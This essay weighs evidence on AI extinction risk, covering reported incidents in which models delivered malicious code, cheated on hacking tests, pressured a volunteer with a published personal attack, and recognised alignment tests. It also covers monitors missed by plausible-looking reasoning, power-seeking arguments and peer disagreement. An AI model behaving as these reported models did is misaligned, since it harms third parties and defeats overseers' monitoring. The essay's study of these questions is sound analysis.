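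The other claim is that AI will kill everyone within ten years, which she puts at 10%. She might think such findings 60% likely in a world that is heading for extinction and 50% likely in one that isn't, since she would expect overeager, badly supervised models at this stage in both. The ratio is then only 1.2, and her credence rises to about 12%. Going through the steps gives a similar answer. If the findings raise the chance of divergent goals from 50% to 60% and change nothing else, a 10% risk along this route becomes 12%. A reader whose low estimate rested on the belief that companies already know how to make their models behave should raise it by much more.

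The kind of misconduct matters too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model most likely misbehaved to finish its assigned task, though they admit this is hard to establish. Nothing in their report suggests that it sought power for its own sake. All their evidence comes from hacking challenges, so it may not apply to other work. But Anthropic describes at least one case outside a test, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind.

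Anthropic's later models did much better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later models also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, as people who expect companies to fix such faults as they appear would predict, or the newer models may only have learned to recognise the test. Until somebody designs a test they can't recognise, the improvement is weak evidence for either explanation.

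The incident also bears on whether people would stop a dangerous system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and investigated. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said people had lumped together several incidents that had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. That is fairly easy to fix, but monitoring may not be enough. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

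### Can the case for doom be tested?

Some of that reasoning was very poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often concluded from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was a planted character. Human programmers who use these assistants keep such files too, so the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer is real or planted (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. The model even cited agreement between independent sources as a sign of a well-made simulation, though such agreement is, if anything, evidence against one.

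In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of similarly fitting every observation to a conclusion they had already reached. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems we already have, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in the danger. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they find instead a dialogue between two aliens and a string of vignettes about an imaginary company.

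An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of real cases, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. Yudkowsky and Soares call these signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so "human drives" would explain the list better. They add that such behaviour is rare. Nick Laing, commenting on a copy of their essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the cases were weak but meaningful evidence, and that driving users to suicide is at least somewhat alien.

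The AISI findings suggest that how rare misconduct is depends on the setting. It may be rare in ordinary chats and still occur in 60% of difficult hacking tasks that researchers designed to tempt a model. The findings don't settle whether the drives are alien or human, since people also often find excuses for what they already want to do, but even human drives would not be very reassuring in something that could defeat all of us.

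Suppose the charge is right and the theory predicts nothing about AI before superintelligence. This would be a serious problem for anyone nearly certain of doom, because no observation could have helped justify that certainty, but it would give no one else a reason to lower their estimate of the risk. A theory that superintelligence will be friendly would be just as untested if it also fit anything we might see beforehand.

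Barnett and colleagues do, however, think the theory makes some predictions. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If this counts against the theory, then the theory is testable. Their complaint is best understood as a dilemma, in which the theory's natural form makes predictions that have held up badly and the form its defenders retreat to makes no predictions.

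Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots repeatedly until they sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are poisoned, which is silly without specific evidence of murderous intent. It is silly because long experience of coworkers has given us a very low prior for poisoning. The cookies themselves don't settle the matter, since a poisoner and a generous coworker would both bring them. Nobody has similar experience of superintelligence, and the dispute is about what the prior should be.

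Yudkowsky also replies that endpoints are easier to predict than the points on the way. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot tea without being able to predict its shape after a minute. But we know this from seeing many ice cubes melt, and we can't learn about extinction that way because it would happen only once.

Still, people can argue for a one-time event from the mechanisms that would produce it. An engineer can predict that a new space probe will burn up without having seen it happen, by testing a piece of its heat shield in a furnace and calculating how hot the probe will get. Researchers can test parts of the case for AI doom in the same way, such as whether training gives models the goals their developers intended, and whether good behaviour survives a long and difficult task. This defence is fair, but it concedes much of what Barnett and colleagues ask for, because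 anyone who argues from mechanisms has to say what each one should produce in today's systems and accept the test results.

### How hard is alignment, and is there only one try?

Barnett and colleagues dispute one of the mechanisms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number inside the model. They think training is more like bringing up a child where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest. The child will very probably come to agree. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer pausing it to run tests and make changes.

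These are reasons to expect training to give better control than evolution did. How much better has to be measured, and the measurements so far are mixed. In one UK AISI analysis, every model sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, but more capable models did not cheat more. This suggests that developers' training choices make a large difference, though none of the developers had made choices good enough to stop the cheating.

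The first of Kraus's three unsettled questions is how hard alignment is. He thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem isn't the same as fixing it, that an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds this too sweeping, since a system might be clever enough to contribute useful ideas and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

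Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. Sable succeeds by getting past one obstacle after another, and he reads these obstacles as a list of defenses to strengthen. Companies could guard their models against theft, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap models could monitor the powerful ones for signs of malice.

Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before superhuman AI arrives. In the story, the company does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague. Kraus considers this implausible and expects visible harms to alarm the public first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", but Kraus thinks they would need another book to defend that claim.

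Much of this argument depends on whether a sharp line separates AI that is too weak to kill us from AI that could. Yudkowsky and Soares say it does. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before AI crosses that line, but the ideas have to work afterward, when a failure is final. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and correct them.

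But even if AI systems gain power gradually, there could still come a point when a mistake is fatal. The risk then depends on whether the faults that show up in weaker systems are the same ones that would matter at that point, and whether the fixes last. Researchers can study this now by checking whether a fix that works on one generation of models still works on the next. If fixes keep failing as models grow more capable, Barnett and colleagues' argument will be hard to defend, but if they keep working, the idea of having only one try looks much less frightening.

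Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky was premature when he once gave a journalist a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. He also says that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

### From useful power to catastrophic ambition

Even an AI with odd goals might leave us alone. The usual reason to think it wouldn't is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that very different systems would therefore seek it. Thorstad argues that this runs three claims together:

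- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- Many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Only the last of these claims supports the conclusion that AI would cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to us.

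Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation s as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward the agent gets in its present situation, and V\*(s) is the most total reward it can collect from there. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values future rewards, and E is the average over the goals it might have. Power is the ability to do well later, whatever the agent turns out to want. Roughly, the theorem is that situations with more options have at least as much power for most ways of assigning the rewards.

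Suppose a patient agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and four of them put the 3 in a corner, so "most" goals favour staying on.

Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and much more argument is needed to get from there to the overthrow of humanity. Second, the same reasoning has the strange implication that if we replaced the off switch with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep, most agents would choose to go there and never leave, which would make the danger easy to fix. Third, if a clever agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

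Thorstad's last objection, about the shuffling of rewards, seems to me the kind that matters most for real systems. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If the values he gives to those two outcomes were swapped, he would become a robber, but this doesn't show how likely he was to turn out that way. Training doesn't give AI systems their goals at random either.

One piece of Thorstad's evidence now looks weaker. To show that language models understand morality, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused, for the right reasons. But Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when AISI asked it about attacking a stranger, and then it attacked. A good answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence of good conduct on a long task. Thorstad's point about degree still holds, since attacking one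 software project is very far from seeking control of the world.

His opponents could answer his objection with evidence. If capable models from ordinary training repeatedly seized far more control than their tasks needed, and fought to keep it, that would support the missing claim. Successful tests of fixes across several generations of models would bear on the claim that there is only one try, and experiments in biology would bear on how quickly a superintelligence could invent weapons. These objections are arguments about the evidence because they name a step, explain why it is weak, and leave their opponents something to investigate.

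By contrast, the rest of the forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* focused on motives. Laing said he found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its writers run a company that speeds up AI. Others replied that Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year, and dozens of comments followed about who stood to gain more, which no discovery about AI could have settled. One participant regretted that only one comment had dealt with the substance.

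### "There is no evidence"

People often say there is no evidence for a catastrophe, which can mean either that nobody has looked or that somebody has looked carefully and found nothing.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows the difference. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), its staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

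How much an empty search should lower an estimate depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone thought it 50% likely that the records held another incident as bad. If nobody searches, the estimate should stay at 50%. A search that would catch such an incident only 20% of the time finds nothing in 80% of cases where there is one, and in every case where there isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8, and an empty search lowers the estimate to 44%. If the search would catch the incident 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.2 and the estimate falls to 17%. Anthropic's wider search did find the four incidents already known, which is some evidence that it works, though unknown incidents may be harder to spot.

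Harms, defending the book, drew a related distinction between lacking arguments for an idea and having arguments against it. A lack of proof, he argued, is only the first, so someone who finds the case for doom unconvincing should return to her prior and defend that. He allowed an exception for theories that predict evidence we should have seen by now. If a theory said that every model as large as Claude would be obviously sociopathic, then millions of pleasant conversations would count heavily against it.

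Reassuring results need the same scrutiny. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. The result is useful, but two of the models often refused to do the work, and researchers can't tell whether a model would have sabotaged a task it refused. UK AISI itself describes tests of this kind as "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Researchers could check how reliable a clean result is by deliberately training some models to sabotage research and counting how many the test catches.

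## Does disagreement among informed people give a reason to be less sure?

Yudkowsky once gave himself a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Bentham's Bulldog puts extinction or permanent disempowerment at 2.6%, and Hamiel finds the prospect of extinction soon preposterous. Their claims differ in detail, but not by enough to explain the gap, and all three can read the same test reports. At least one of them has badly misjudged the evidence, and each presumably thinks the mistake is someone else's. Should they all be less sure once they know what the others think?

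Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself and about as good at judging the question. The argument for becoming less sure when one's peers disagree is the strongest of the modesty arguments, and it draws heavily on a four-page mathematical paper from the 1970s.

### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start with the same prior for an event and then receive different information must have equal new credences if those credences are common knowledge between them. Common knowledge is much stronger than knowledge, because each person has to know the other's credence, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

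The proof starts with all the possibilities that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private information sorts them into groups, and she can tell which group contains the truth but not which possibility in that group is true. Her credence is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q, in every group. The event therefore has probability q across all the groups together. Ben's information sorts the same possibilities into different groups, and by the same reasoning the event has probability r, his credence, across all of them. Because they share a prior, these two probabilities must be equal, so q = r.

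Two people can each know the other's credence and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, somebody draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Ann's credence is 1/2, as it would be for any card, and Ben's is 1/3, because he has ruled out the 4. Each can work out the other's credence, but Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, in which case Ann couldn't tell whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. This is why their credences can still differ.

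Ann and Ben now tell each other their probabilities. Ben announces 1/3, which tells Ann that the card isn't the 4. If she had seen a high card, she would now know it was the 3, and her probability would drop to zero. She stays at 1/2, so Ben learns that the card is low and goes up to 1/2 himself. They now agree without having given any reasons, and they didn't compromise, since Ben moved all the way to Ann's probability.

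People who disagree sometimes end up midway between their original estimates. Suppose two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads should think heads 2/3 likely on the next toss, and the one who sees tails should think it 1/3 likely. If each knows the other tossed once, both move to 1/2 when they compare figures. But three heads and a tail would also have given 2/3, and one head and three tails would have given 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably lean towards their own figure at first, and they have to keep exchanging revised figures until they agree.

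The theorem also requires both people to update correctly and to trust each other to do so. Aumann doubted how well it describes real people, who often respect one another's opinions and "nevertheless disagree heartily". He suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. He also thought it made sense to reconcile probabilities when people are in effect swapping information, but not when they simply have different priors. That limits the theorem's use for AI risk, where the argument over poisoned cookies turned out to be about the prior.

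### From ideal reasoners to people

In 2006, Yudkowsky described and rejected what he called the modesty argument. According to this argument, if ideal reasoners always end up agreeing, then people who have heard each other's reasons and still disagree should each treat the other's doubt as further evidence and keep adjusting their views until they agree. The economist Robin Hanson was his main opponent.

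Yudkowsky objected that this reverses cause and effect. Accurate maps of a city agree, but five maps drawn at home with the curtains closed can match without being accurate. Aumann's reasoners agree because each follows the evidence, and people who aim directly at agreement may lose the accuracy that made it worth having. The card game supports him, because Ann would have become less accurate if she had moved halfway towards Ben's 1/3 out of politeness.

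Forecast scoring gives a better argument for compromise than politeness does. A common way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so that 0 is perfect and large negative numbers are bad. Suppose one person says 99% and another says 2%. If the event happens, they score −0.01 and −3.91, which averages −1.96, while a forecast halfway between them scores −0.68. If it doesn't happen, they score −4.61 and −0.02, which averages −2.31, while the halfway forecast scores −0.70. In both cases the halfway forecast beats the pair's average score, but it does worse than whichever of them was right.

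So compromise is a good bet for someone who can't tell which of the two she is. But some people seem to have no reason to doubt themselves. Yudkowsky's example was a customer of the telephone company Verizon who spent a long call failing to convince five levels of staff that 0.002 dollars is not 0.002 cents. Hanson replied that people are far too quick to assume they are in that position, so feeling obviously right is a poor guide without other evidence. Another participant, Carl Shulman, suggested what that evidence could be. The customer might have excellent mathematics results, the staff were all reading the same computer display, and conceding the point would have cost the company a lot of money. These facts favour the customer without anyone first having to decide who was right about the cents.

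### Equal weight

Suppose two people have thermometers that have been equally reliable, and one reads 68 degrees while the other reads 72. Neither person should favour a reading merely because it came from his own thermometer. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, uses this case to explain why many philosophers hold the equal-weight view, that a peer's opinion should count for exactly as much as one's own. On this view, if an agnostic gives the existence of God a credence of 0.5 and an atheist who is her peer gives it 0.1, both should move to 0.3.

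Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that it leads to absurdity to give your own opinion more weight than that of someone you consider equally reliable. Two friends judge a long series of horse races, and neither has any reason to think the other is worse at it. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70 of them and conclude that she is a much better judge than her friend. She would reach that conclusion without looking up any results, just by comparing their opinions and giving more weight to her own.

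Elga's exact rule is that when a person finds that someone disagrees with her, her probability of being right should equal the probability she would have assigned before thinking the issue through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. This doesn't always mean splitting the difference. If she knew beforehand that her friend can't think straight in hot weather, and would have been 80% confident of being right if they disagreed in hot weather, she should be 80% confident when they disagree on a hot day. The rule also lets a diner stay confident when he works out that each person owes $28 for a modest meal and his friend says $280. Before doing the sum, he would have said that anyone who came up with a wildly implausible share had probably made a mistake.

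With AI, it is much harder to assess the disputants independently of the dispute. People who think the case for doom is silly will count Yudkowsky's belief in it against his judgement, while people who find the case compelling will count that belief in his favour. Elga's rule forbids both inferences, so they would have to judge him by his work on other questions, or by earlier forecasts that have already come true or failed.

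A common objection to equal weight is that it would leave people with no convictions on any controversial matter. Another is that a person with 99 peers would have to give her own careful thinking a weight of one in a hundred. Elga replies that equal weight has neither consequence, because people who disagree about one controversial issue usually disagree about many connected ones. Even setting abortion aside, two people who disagree about it usually each think the other is wrong about a good deal else, and so needn't count the other as a peer. The people whom someone does count as peers on a controversial issue tend to hold views like her own. This reply makes equal weight easier to accept but also much less demanding, since it might let Yudkowsky and Hamiel each dismiss the other.

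### Weighing people by reliability

Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, defended an even more demanding version in a 2017 essay. *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]*, a later summary by another writer, describes his method, which is to estimate how reliable each person is on the question, find out what each of them thinks based on their own reasoning, and average those views, weighted by reliability. One's own opinion counts the same way as anyone else's.

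In the summary's example, two people are equally good at identifying trees, but one is 30% sure that a tree is an oak and the other is 60% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 45%, and Lewis argues that the tree-spotters should too. The first spotter already took the leaves he studied into account when he arrived at 30%, so he would count them twice if he also used them to pull the average back towards 30%. If the second spotter were reliable enough to deserve three times as much weight as the first, the answer would be 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 60%, or 52.5%.

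Lewis also points out that averaging cancels errors. If people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of ten guesses typically has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. In practice, he recommends believing the experts when they agree and being very unsure when they don't. He asks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased how they are any better themselves. He says anyone who thinks the experts have missed an argument should show it to them and see how much they change their minds.

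In the case of AI, suppose a believer in doom puts its probability at 99% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. If they are peers and use the simple average, each has to move 48.5 percentage points, to 50.5%. Some people prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The believer's odds are 99 to 1 and the sceptic's are 1 to 49, so the result is √(99 × 1/49), or about 1.42 to 1, a probability of 59%. The believer then comes down by 40 points and the sceptic goes up by 57.

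People who tell Yudkowsky to be humbler because informed people disagree with him don't usually offer to raise their own estimates to 59%. They may say that he isn't their peer, or that most informed people agree with them. Both could well be true, and the number of people on each side does affect the average. With nine sceptics at 2% and one believer at 99%, the simple average falls to 11.7% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 4.6%. Both figures are still higher than the sceptics' original 2%.

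The choice of averaging method therefore matters. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, found that in Elga's framework it can matter whether people give each other equal weight before or after they take in other evidence. Simple averaging has this problem. If two people at 90% and 10% average to 50% and then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, they end at 75%. If they see the evidence first, they move to 96% and 25%, and then average to about 61%. Geometric averaging of the odds gives 75% in either order, which is a fairly good reason to prefer it.

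### When two opinions should add up

A deeper fault of both kinds of average is that the result always falls between the opinions that went in. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the 2006 discussion, gave a counterexample. Two coins are tossed and both land heads. One person sees only the first coin, the other sees only the second, and each says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Once they hear each other's estimates, they should both go to 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero.

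Less extreme cases work the same way. Suppose two people each start at 50%, look at separate evidence and arrive at 80%. Each must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who has both pieces should multiply even odds by 4 × 4, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. Their agreement justifies more confidence than either had alone. If they had both read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and they should stay at 80%.

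The effect is more surprising with the numbers people quote about AI. Suppose two researchers have each looked at different evidence and both put the risk of extinction at 10%. If they both started at 1%, each has seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 11, and someone who trusts both should put the risk at 55%. If they both started at 50%, each has seen evidence that divided the odds by 9, and the combined figure is about 1.2%. Two estimates of 10% could therefore be a reason for alarm or for relief. A listener can't tell which from the estimates alone, and this is a serious limitation of any method that uses nothing else.

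### Evidence about the reasoner

Philosophers argue that someone who has already seen all the evidence can still have reason to be moved by another person's opinion, because it is evidence about how reliable their own reasoning is. They call this higher-order evidence, to distinguish it from evidence about the subject.

*Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen, 2026) describes a man in a sealed chamber who does a calculation and feels sure of the answer. Then he learns that the air is so thin that people in his state feel perfectly clear-headed but get such sums right only about one time in six. The oxygen level has no bearing on what the correct answer is, but he would be foolish to stay confident, and about 1/6 is a reasonable credence for the answer he reached. In a more everyday case, a teacher learns that people like him tend to mark papers differently according to the name at the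 top, though he has never noticed himself doing so. If he refuses to mark anonymously because he is confident that his marks are fair, he is ignoring good evidence about his own judgement.

Disagreement can supply the same kind of evidence. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Alice and Benita are equally good reasoners with the same facts about a murder, but Alice concludes that the butler is innocent and Benita that he is guilty. Benita's verdict seems to be evidence that Alice has made a mistake. Dorst (2019), in *Modest epistemology*, argues that disagreement is evidence of this kind only because it is rational to be unsure whether one is thinking rationally. If Alice could be certain that she had weighed everything perfectly, she could conclude from Benita's verdict only that Benita had made a mistake.

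Higher-order evidence is real evidence, then, but doubt about one's own reasoning doesn't always move credence in the same direction. Suppose a reader starts at 10% on AI extinction, works through the arguments and decides that the danger is real. She thinks she would reach this verdict 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 19, so her credence rises to 68%. Then she learns that her judgement on such questions is barely better than a coin toss, and that the figures should have been 60% and 40%. The ratio falls to 1.5 and her credence to 14%.

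The same correction applies to a reader who also started at 10% but decided that the danger is imaginary. Her reasoning, with a ratio of 1 to 19, had lowered her estimate to 0.6%. If she learns that her reasoning is poor, so that 40% and 60% replace 5% and 95%, her estimate must rise to about 7%. In both cases, the reader loses most of what her reasoning had contributed and returns to near her prior. Telling someone that she is not clever enough to work out whether AI is dangerous therefore gives her no reason to conclude that it's safe.

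### The person who got it right

Suppose the public evidence about some risk supports a credence of 20%. One person weighs it correctly and says 20%, but her peer misjudges it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this treats them alike when only one of them has made a mistake. Worse, if two people both misjudge the evidence and say 70% and 90%, the equal-weight view implies that they are reasonable to settle on 80%, although nothing they have seen supports it.

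Kelly instead proposes the total-evidence view, on which reasonable belief depends on all the evidence one has, including both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. The person who correctly said 20% should perhaps move a little, because a peer's disagreement is some evidence against her answer. But the original evidence still supports her answer, so she needn't move halfway towards her peer's.

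He also questions whether small disagreements need any response. If two people have the same evidence, and one is at 0.7 and the other slightly lower, each may accept that the other's figure is perfectly reasonable, in which case it is unclear why either should move. A defender of equal weight can insist that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which philosophers call the uniqueness thesis. That is a very strong claim, especially for AI extinction, where hardly anybody would say that 10% is rational and 12% is a mistake. Kelly's point would let Hubinger keep his estimate when a colleague said 12%, but it wouldn't help with a colleague who said 0.1% or 99%, because no plausible range of reasonable opinion is that wide.

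The obvious reply to Kelly is that the person who reasoned correctly can't tell that she did, because getting the evidence wrong would have felt the same. Elga adds that even if one friend judged the horse races better, comparing notes wouldn't give her any evidence of it. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that equal weight, "or something in the neighborhood", has to be correct. *More hope for conciliationism* points out that whether one revises the belief or keeps it, one seems to be ignoring part of the total evidence.

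Elga and Kelly are partly answering different questions. Kelly describes what the evidence supports, and Elga describes what a fallible person can safely do with it. On Kelly's view, when someone deciding what to think about AI learns that a well-informed person disagrees, she has a reason to recheck the argument step by step, and what she finds bears on how sure she should be. Finding the step where they disagree and showing that the other person misread a test result would remove the symmetry between them, but finding only that they weigh the same considerations differently would not.

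### Counting an opinion twice

Lewis noticed that when modest people listen to each other, some opinions can be counted more than once. For example, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. After hearing Adam, Beatrice moves to 60% and says so in public. Charlie, who thinks 40%, then averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. This counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60% is already an average of his view and hers. If Charlie had used Beatrice's original 40%, he would have got 53%.

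The remedy is to distinguish two credences. A person's own-lights credence is how likely she thinks a claim is before counting other people's opinions, and her all-things-considered credence is how likely she thinks it is afterwards. Lewis recommends using the second to make decisions but usually reporting the first, because other people need it for their own averages. Reporting both is better still, as in "the arguments alone would put me at 30%, but so many good people disagree that I'm really at 15%".

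Almost nobody does this when talking about AI. When Hubinger said "more than 10%", he might have been reporting what his own work on alignment suggests, or he might already have adjusted for colleagues who are more or less worried. Anyone who averages his figure with theirs could be counting the same opinions more than once. This is a more precise version of Cantrill's worry that Coxon had got his fear from somebody else, and it applies equally to people who are calm because everyone around them is calm.

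Groups need members who think for themselves. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, imagines 99 jurors who hear the same evidence and vote without conferring. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A juror may know that the majority is more reliable than she is, but if all the jurors tried to vote with the expected majority, that advantage would vanish. Daoust concludes that a juror is allowed to keep using her own, less reliable standards, because the group is more reliable only if its members do so. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd that guesses a cow's weight one person at a time, and found that the more each person deferred to the average so far, the more slowly the crowd closed in on the right answer.

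This removes one bad reason for telling people to keep quiet. A researcher who estimates the risk at 90% from her own reasoning can say so while admitting that she would bet on a much lower figure after taking everyone else's views into account. A researcher whose own estimate is 0.1% can report it with the same kind of caveat.

### Must modest people doubt modesty?

Weatherson points out that philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view itself. Lewis admits that most of the people he would regard as experts reject anything as strong as his version. This looks like a refutation, because a consistently modest person should then give up modesty, or at least much of it.

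In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a view on which people should always give ground is incoherent, and proposes that they give ground on many questions but not on disagreement itself. His reason for this exception, which may seem like special pleading, is that any method for forming beliefs has to recommend itself over its rivals, much as readers couldn't go on trusting a consumer magazine that rated a rival magazine above itself. Christensen objects that philosophers reach theories of disagreement by the same sort of thinking that leads them to all their other disputed theories, so it is unclear why that thinking would be trustworthy only here.

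His own answer is that modest people can doubt modesty and remain modest. He imagines a beginning student, Modini, who is 95% sure of one solution to a well-known puzzle about rational choice. She learns that a little over 70% of specialists agree with her and more than 20% favour the rival solution, so she lowers her confidence to 75%. Then some older students convince her that truly rational people rely on their own minds and ignore evidence that they might be mistaken. She now suspects that her 75% is irrational but keeps it.

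It is usually a mistake to hold a belief one thinks is irrational. When the man in the chamber learns that thin air has made his belief irrational, he also learns that it is probably false. But Modini has learned only that her belief isn't "rational" in the older students' odd sense. That has no bearing on whether the solution is correct, so she has no reason to change her belief.

Earlier defenders of this approach, including Christensen, said that Modini is entitled to her 75% because she expects it to be more accurate than 95%. Christensen now thinks this is too demanding, partly because people also disagree about what makes a credence accurate. Suppose a credence's inaccuracy is its distance from the truth, with truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a credence of 0.6 in heads has an expected inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Complete certainty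 of heads has an expected inaccuracy of 0.40. Someone who held this theory would expect certainty to be more accurate, but she would still be right to stay at 0.6.

If Christensen is right, the self-defeat objection fails. Even if he is wrong, it does little to undermine the everyday practice of becoming less sure when others disagree. In one of Lewis's examples, a man who believes the rubbish goes out on Thursday sees on Tuesday morning that all his neighbours have put out their bins. He should doubt his memory, even if he hasn't settled the theory of disagreement.

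### Throwing away what one knows about oneself

Yudkowsky attacked modesty more generally in a 2017 book. He thinks modest people make themselves ignore most of what they know. By his account, a modest person who has studied how people go wrong and practised correcting for it has to describe herself only as "a person who thinks her methods are good", and then assume that she is as unreliable as the average person who fits that description, a group that includes cranks.

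Applied strictly, this rule gives ridiculous results. Nearly everyone who has believed themselves to be a superintelligence has been mentally ill, so the first real one would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient. People often believe in their dreams that they are awake, so anyone awake would have to allow a roughly one-in-three chance of being asleep. Most people believe in God, but a defender of modesty who was arguing with Yudkowsky refused to defer to them. Yudkowsky says that once people can refuse in one case, they are using their own judgement about when to defer, which is all he was arguing for.

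The standard response is that any crank could say the same. Yudkowsky answers that a crank can abuse any rule, so there is no point in designing rules of thought around cranks. This seems right as far as it goes. A person should use everything she knows about how reliable she is, including a good record on similar questions.

But Lewis can agree with all that, because his average gives reliable people more weight. He denies that many people have good evidence of being exceptional. Both men appeal to track records but read them differently. Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming him and others, and that he hadn't. Lewis looked at the record of Yudkowsky's circle and saw one big success, spotting the importance of AI early, and little else. He thought that even the best contrarians do better than chance but are right no more than half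 the time. Whether Yudkowsky deserves extra weight on extinction depends on that record and on how reliable surveys and forecasts by other AI experts have been.

Yudkowsky is more modest in practice than his arguments suggest. He describes spending about two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back), against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed miserably. He already knew that she was often right, but he learned that she could be right even after hearing and rejecting his reasons, and he has hesitated to disagree with her in that situation ever since. He says he extends a similar courtesy to Nick Bostrom. So he does treat the disagreement of particular people as evidence, once experience has shown him how much weight to give it.

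### How far to move

How much weight someone's disagreement about AI deserves depends on how good their judgement is, what they have seen, and whose opinions they have already absorbed. Hubinger has worked inside a leading laboratory, so his worry may reflect evidence that outsiders lack. A critic who has seen only the public reports lacks such evidence, but she may have found a flaw in the argument that Hubinger overlooked. Someone who has taken their view from Hubinger or Marcus adds almost no further evidence.

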